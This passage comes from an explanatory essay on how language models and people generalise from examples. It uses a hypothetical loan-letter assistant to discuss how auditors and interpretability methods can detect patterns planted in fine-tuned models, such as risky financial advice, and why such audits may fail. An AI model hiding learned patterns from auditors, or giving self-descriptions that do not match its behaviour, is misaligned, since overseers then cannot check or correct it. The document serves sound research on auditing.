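Bazigaran and Sohn then changed parts of the Bayesian model to see which version best matched each learner. The table shows the average distance between each version's answers and the learner's, where 0 would be a perfect match and 1 the worst possible:

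| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, with rules and number ranges equally likely at first | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, with the preference for rules adjusted to fit | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No preference for smaller patterns | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the single most probable pattern | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only the pattern that best explains the examples, ignoring priors | 0.66 | 0.42 |

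The model in the last row fits people worst and o1-mini best. Without priors, the size principle always picks the smallest pattern that contains the examples, and for a single example that pattern has one member. This would explain why o1-mini did not go beyond its first number. People instead weighed many patterns at once and relied on their priors, and a model without the size principle fitted them slightly better than the first version with it. This is some evidence against the idea that people reliably favour smaller patterns, and it agrees with the earlier evidence that they often don't treat examples as random draws.

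Three other models from that time gave less systematic answers than o1-mini. Newer models can still differ from people. *CogGym* (2026) describes a case in which the examples were 15, 39 and 35. Only two of 11 people thought 41 was likely to come next, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 accepted it in every run because all the numbers were odd. The researchers picked this case from among the largest disagreements they found, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

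These models had their examples in the prompt, but the assistant learned by fine-tuning, which can go wrong in other ways. Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, taught people and models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by their skill at chess. The learners practised only on neighbouring pairs in the ranking, always in the same order. If they had learned that Lincoln was better than Presley, they might be tested on whether Presley was worse than Lincoln, or on how Lincoln compared with someone further down.

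People answered 86% to 90% of the test questions correctly, depending on whether the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as one might expect, or below him. The fine-tuned models, which had 67 to 70 billion parameters, scored 73% to 79%. They answered every practised item correctly but did no better than chance when the names were swapped. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Han and McClelland excluded 18 of the 72 participants for not learning the practised items well enough.

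The difference seems to come from what people did with the examples. Of the 54 who remained, 37 reported relying during the test on a ranking of all five names, which nobody had asked them to make. These 37 were about ten percentage points more accurate than the rest. When Han and McClelland put the finished ranking in a model's prompt, the model answered almost perfectly. It could use the schema but had not formed it, much as many students could use the fortress story only after a hint.

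An auditor could be misled by the assistant's description of its own behaviour. Suppose a loan officer asks the assistant which applicants it discourages. The assistant learned to write letters, but nothing in its training required it to state a rule describing them. Its answer may have little to do with its letters, so the auditor should test the letters themselves.

### When meaning carries the generalisation

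*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (October 2026) suggests when a model will generalise as people do. People and models learned the invented verb "blorked" only from active sentences, such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___". They then had to place the right nouns in passive sentences, such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___".

In the first experiment, white things blorked red things, a relation that no English verb expresses. In the second, buildings blorked vehicles, much as a garage might "house" a car. The 40 people in each experiment did about as well with passive sentences as with active ones, but every model did worse with the passive. A third experiment tested only models, and in it people blorked drinks. "Blorked" could then mean something like "sipped", and some models handled the passive without difficulty.

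The models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the researchers had excluded 38 of 118 people, mostly for not learning the active sentences. Still, the result fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly selects from what a model already knows. A model that can treat "blorked" as a kind of drinking can handle the passive without being trained on it. If the same holds for larger models, the assistant should generalise most easily when the staff letters resemble something familiar, such as a loan officer who distrusts the self-employed. It may do worse with a rule that is specific to the lender and that nobody writes about.

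There is also good evidence for the comparison. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) used a task in which people see coloured shapes and work out what makes some of them "wudsy". The rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object". Bayesian models with built-in logical concepts had been the best account of how people learn such rules. Across four experiments, language models matched people's behaviour at least as well, although nobody had built any logic into them.

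However, the language models also made different predictions from the Bayesian ones about which rules people infer. Two learners can therefore give very similar answers in an experiment and still have different rules, which would give different answers on other examples. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization* draws a similar conclusion from the wider literature, that AI systems use the same mechanisms as people (simple rules, similarity and abstract rules) but differ in how they abstract patterns and apply them to new things. These differences often make AI systems better than people at generalising, and sometimes worse.

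It is therefore safest for an auditor to treat the fourth premise as a source of guesses. The letters may well follow a pattern that a person would infer from the same examples, but the auditor can only find out by checking further letters.

### Patterns that have no name

An auditor can test and discard a wrong guess, but it is harder to know what to do if the right answer isn't a concept anybody has. Ilievski and colleagues point out that people bring common sense to their examples, including ideas about causes, whereas statistical models typically rely on correlations. A loan officer might think that uneven income causes missed repayments, but a model doesn't need that explanation if a mixture of clues predicts the letters well enough.

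Suppose the assistant in effect adds up points. An application gets two points for the word "invoice", one for "seasonal" and one for being longer than 300 words, and the assistant sends a discouraging letter to anyone who scores three or more. The florist's short application mentions invoices and seasonal takings, so it scores three. If the auditor removes "seasonal", it scores two and the florist gets an encouraging letter. A roofer's long application contains both words and scores four. Removing "seasonal" lowers the score to three, so the roofer still gets a discouraging letter.

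Each pair of applications is a valid near miss, but together they suggest that the word matters for florists and not for roofers. The auditor may record an exception for florists and never discover the points. Comparing cases one feature at a time works best when a pattern depends on a few features that are each necessary, as with the arch, but a real model could combine thousands of clues.

But people have loose concepts too. Ilievski and colleagues describe theories in which people group things by their similarity to a typical example, or to examples they remember, without using a definition. In one demonstration, people called the same object a cup, a bowl or a vase depending on whether they imagined it with soup or flowers. An experienced auditor might likewise learn to predict the assistant's letters without being able to explain how.

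That may sometimes be enough. Ilievski and colleagues argue that people and AI systems can work together effectively if a model's results match human concepts, even when the process behind them doesn't. The lender can also correct letters without naming the pattern, as long as it knows what the letters should say. But a feel for the assistant's habits is hard to pass on to a colleague, and that feel may fail with unfamiliar applicants. *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* recommends testing AI systems on variations of a task and examining how they solve it, not just how often they are right.

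Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, can help with this. Researchers could look for a pattern of internal activity behind the discouraging letters, as OpenAI did for emergent misalignment, and weaken it to see which letters change. They can do this even if they can't name the pattern. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also traces such internal parts back to the training data that shaped them, then changes that data to check the connection.

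If the auditor wants a name for the internal pattern, someone usually has to look at the texts that make it strong and work out what they share. This is also schema induction, and it can produce a neat but wrong label. "Small businesses" would fit the florist, the roofer and most other high scorers in the points example. The auditor should look for counter-evidence, such as small businesses that leave the pattern weak. A name that fails this test may still be useful as a rough description, if the report says it is only that.

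### Test models that are too easy to read

Researchers often test interpretability methods and AI auditors on models with a planted pattern. They often plant the pattern through narrow fine-tuning, in which all the examples concern one subject or behaviour. Models trained this way may be much easier to interpret than ordinary ones.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested 33 models of this kind. Some had learned false facts about baking, for instance, and others had learned to give risky financial advice. The method compares each model with its original version:

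1. Give both models the same 10,000 ordinary texts, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Record each model's activations for the first five words or word-pieces of every text.
3. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each of the five positions.
4. Translate the average differences into words, or add them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes to exaggerate whatever the training changed.

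For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words that came out included "stocks" and "options", even though the texts were unrelated to the training. An AI auditor based on GPT-5 with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as one that could only talk to the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details, but a ratio that large is possible only if the other auditor scored close to zero.

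The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. When every example is about finance, a model can improve its predictions by predicting finance-related words more often, whatever the text. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the planted behaviour less well. An ordinary chatbot learns from varied conversations, so its unwanted patterns may leave no such trace.

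This casts some doubt on any audit method that has succeeded only with planted patterns. The same doubt may apply to AuditBench, although the tools that helped most there relied on what the models wrote. The trace experiment doesn't show how much easier narrow training made those audits.

The loan assistant is a narrowly fine-tuned model, so these tests may be more realistic for the lender than for the developer of a general chatbot. If the lender has access to the original model's internals, it could try the same comparison. But it would learn little from finding words like "loan", "income" and "self-employed", because the staff letters are about those things whether the assistant learned (a), (b) or (c).

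To test its auditors, a lender could plant pattern (b) in two practice models, training one on the letters alone and the other on the same letters mixed into a large amount of ordinary text. Before the audit, it would have to check that both models discourage self-employed high earners about equally often, since mixing can weaken a pattern or make it appear only in certain contexts. If the auditors find the pattern in the first model but miss it in the second, their success with the first is a poor guide to how they would do with a model that learned its habits from a large mixed corpus.
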